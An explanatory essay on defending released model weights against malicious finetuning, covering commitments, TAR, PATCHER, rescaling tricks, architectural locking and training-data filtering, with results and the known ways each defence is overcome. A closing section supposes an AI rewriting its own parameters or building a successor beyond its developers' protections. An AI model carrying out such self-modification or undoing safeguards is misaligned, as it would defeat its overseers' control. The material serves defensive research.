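Cryptographers call a commitment "binding" because it ties the developer to a claim about the parameters, but the parameters remain as easy to change as before. Anyone who downloads the four-number model can change the 8 to a 9 and run the result on their own computer. The new model no longer matches the published 47, but nobody will notice unless they ask for a proof. A commitment therefore helps a customer or regulator check that a company still runs the model they inspected, but it does little to stop a thief from modifying the model.

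### Training with the attacker in mind

Tamper-resistant weights are meant to make the change itself difficult. The idea goes back to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, who wanted an attacker to be no better off with the released model than with an untrained one. They measure the attacker's advantage as

best result from the released model − best result from a random model

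where the attacker trains both on the same small set of examples of the forbidden task. If the advantage is zero or less, the released model is no help.

To make a model resist further training on a forbidden task, the developer simulates an attacker's attempt at that training. An inner loop copies the model and trains the copy on the forbidden task for a few steps. An outer loop adjusts the original so that such copies do badly at the forbidden task, while the original stays good at the task the developer wants to keep.

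Henderson and colleagues tried this on a very small language model that reads short biographies. They wanted it to recognise people's professions but not their gender. They had to replace every pronoun with "they" or "their", because otherwise even an untrained network could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. After the treatment, attackers who searched through 50 combinations of training settings did about as well with the released model as with a random one. Rehearsing 16 steps of the attack was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An older method that removes gender information without rehearsing any retraining did not hinder the attackers.

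The experiment covered a single pair of tasks, and the attackers were short of data rather than computing power. The method also requires the developer to know the forbidden task in advance and collect examples of it.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, brought the idea to a model with eight billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and minimises

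λ₁ × average over attacks of L_resist(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_keep(θ)

θ stands for the released parameters, and attack(θ) for the parameters after a simulated attack, in this case 64 steps of training on forbidden material. L_resist is low when the attacked model still fails at the forbidden subject. L_keep is low when the released model still predicts harmless text well and represents it internally as before. The two λ's set the weight of each goal.

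The choice of L_resist was crucial. When the team made the attacker's loss as high as possible, the model learned to produce a huge loss in the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker then recovered. It worked better to reward the attacked model for spreading its probabilities evenly over many possible next tokens, which eventually held the attacker back throughout the simulated attack.

The team tested TAR with up to 26 kinds of attack, most of them 500 steps long. The forbidden knowledge was related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and the team measured it with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score 25%.

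| Subject | Forbidden questions, no defence | Forbidden questions, TAR after attacks | General questions, before and after adding TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

After the same attacks, a model protected with the older method, RMU, was back to 64.9% on biology questions, so TAR was an improvement. But TAR lowered scores on general questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer who wants people to use the model. TAR was also less reliable against attacks that differed from the simulated ones, such as some that train only a small set of added parameters.

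According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of further training, but other teams have overcome many of these defences in tests and found that the best withstand only several hundred steps.

### Longer rehearsals

TAR keeps its simulated attacks to 64 steps because it has to run new ones for every adjustment to the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a paper mostly from Tsinghua University, reduces the computation by reusing each attack. Its method, PATCHER, trains a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and records how far each parameter has moved. It then trains the original for 1,000 steps to respond safely both as it is and with those movements added. In the flat-price model, if an attack moved w from 3 to 5, the developer would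 look for a value of w where both w and w + 2 give acceptable prices. PATCHER repeats this process 15 times, with a new attack each time.

The main test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The attackers trained it for 2,000 steps on a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems. The protected model then gave harmful answers to 18% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training, and it learned the mathematics about as well as that model. Protecting the model took a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training, or about one and a half times as long when the attacks and the defence ran in parallel.

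These are the developers' own figures. The protection depended heavily on the attacker's data. With harmful examples from another collection, the rate was 71%, barely below the 76% for ordinary safety training. The defence also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. PATCHER protects the model's tendency to refuse, but the dangerous knowledge presumably remains in the parameters.

### Why slow training is hard to guarantee

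A developer can easily write a model in a form that is awkward to train. Suppose a model multiplies its input by u = 3 and then by v = 1, and an attacker wants the product of u and v to be 4. With an input of 1 and a step size of 0.01, one training step adds 0.01 to u and 0.03 to v, which raises the product to about 3.1. If the developer instead releases u = 3,000 and v = 0.001, the model gives exactly the same answers, but a training step with the same step size adds 30 to v, and the product jumps to about 90,000. The attacker would need a step size about a million times smaller, and in a large network steps that small would hardly change the other parameters.

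Rosati and colleagues developed a version of this trick for large models that stretches the parameters of selected layers and adds new layers to cancel the effect. Treating ten layers of a model with 20 billion parameters takes less than 15 seconds. They prove that this slows ordinary training. They also prove that an attacker who knows enough can undo it, and the whole class of similar defences, with only a linear increase in the size of the model. In the small example, the attacker divides u by 1,000 and multiplies v by 1,000. The trick may still deter careless misuse, but they conclude that stopping determined attackers will take methods that do more than control the speed of training.

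Developers also can't easily hide the awkwardness by training it into the model. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, point out that the defender would be using training to find parameters that resist training, while the attacker has the same tools. When they tried it on a tiny network that reads handwritten digits, none of their training runs found suitable parameters without changing the network's answers, even though rescaling like that of u and v shows that such parameters exist.

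Sakamoto and colleagues' own method, developed at Apple, changes the architecture so that training takes more memory. A machine that runs a model can discard each layer's result once the next layer has used it, but a machine that trains the model normally has to keep all the results to calculate corrections to the parameters. The method therefore replaces certain large blocks with long chains of thin layers that give nearly the same output. For example, a block might have 150 million parameters and work on lists of 4,096 numbers. A thin layer that compresses each list to 64 numbers and expands it again needs about half a million parameters, so about 280 of these layers have as many parameters as the original block, and all of their results take up memory during training.

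They call a model locked by a factor κ if

cost of adapting the locked model ≥ κ × cost of adapting the original

for any new task. For an attacker who retrains in the ordinary way, they show that κ grows at least in proportion to the width of the list divided by the width of the squeeze, here 4,096 ÷ 64. They also tried attacks designed for this defence, such as retraining only some of the parameters or converting the chains back into ordinary blocks, and report that none made adaptation cheap again. Nobody outside the team appears to have confirmed this yet.

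The lock makes retraining more expensive whatever the subject, including when the retraining is harmless. It is useful only against attackers who cannot afford to distil a comparable model from the locked one's outputs. A single well-funded group could also unlock the model and share the unlocked version with everyone else.

### Leaving the knowledge out

An attacker cannot restore knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data for several models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stronger filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. For part of the training, they used a more precise version, in which a small language model selected which of the flagged documents to delete. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for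 training.

The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, then trained the finished models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of the added safeguards but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

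This is the strongest resistance among these methods, but it is still small compared with the effort of training the model. The attack used about one 1,800th as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make, which would deter an amateur more than a government.

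As with selective gradient masking, a user can still put the missing knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a summary of a relevant biology paper, the models answered questions about it well. Adding a safeguard that scrambles the model's processing of harmful text prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and a supplied text together. A company that keeps its parameters secret could use this weakness to give trusted customers access to a database of sensitive biology while withholding it from everyone else.

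Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in few documents. It works less well for general tendencies, and other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into harmful behaviour. Teaching false facts was not a good substitute for filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately wrong biology texts to the training data, the filtered models often did better on the test, perhaps because they still learned the vocabulary. The main results come from multiple-choice questions and fairly weak models, so they don't establish how long a frontier model would lack the filtered knowledge.

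### An AI that edits itself or builds a successor

Protected parameters could stop an AI from improving itself directly, by rewriting its own parameters. If every chip available to the AI loads only parameters that match a published commitment, the rewritten version won't run. If the parameters are tamper-resistant, the rewriting will also be slow.

An AI can help build a better one without changing its own parameters. It can write training code, prepare data, suggest new architectures and judge the results. The successor starts with new parameters, which the protection on the old ones does not cover. The developer can also afford to train a comparable model from scratch, a case that Sakamoto and colleagues exclude from their guarantee.

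AI companies say that their models already do much of this work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *Research acceleration*, also from September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Both companies are measuring their own products, so the figures are better evidence that AI is doing more of this work than of exactly how much it does.

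A developer could in principle filter AI research out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. The model would know less about building a successor, but it could still read any papers it was given. Much of the work is also ordinary programming and mathematics, and filtering those out would ruin the model for most customers. The companies best placed to apply such a filter also want their models to do this research.
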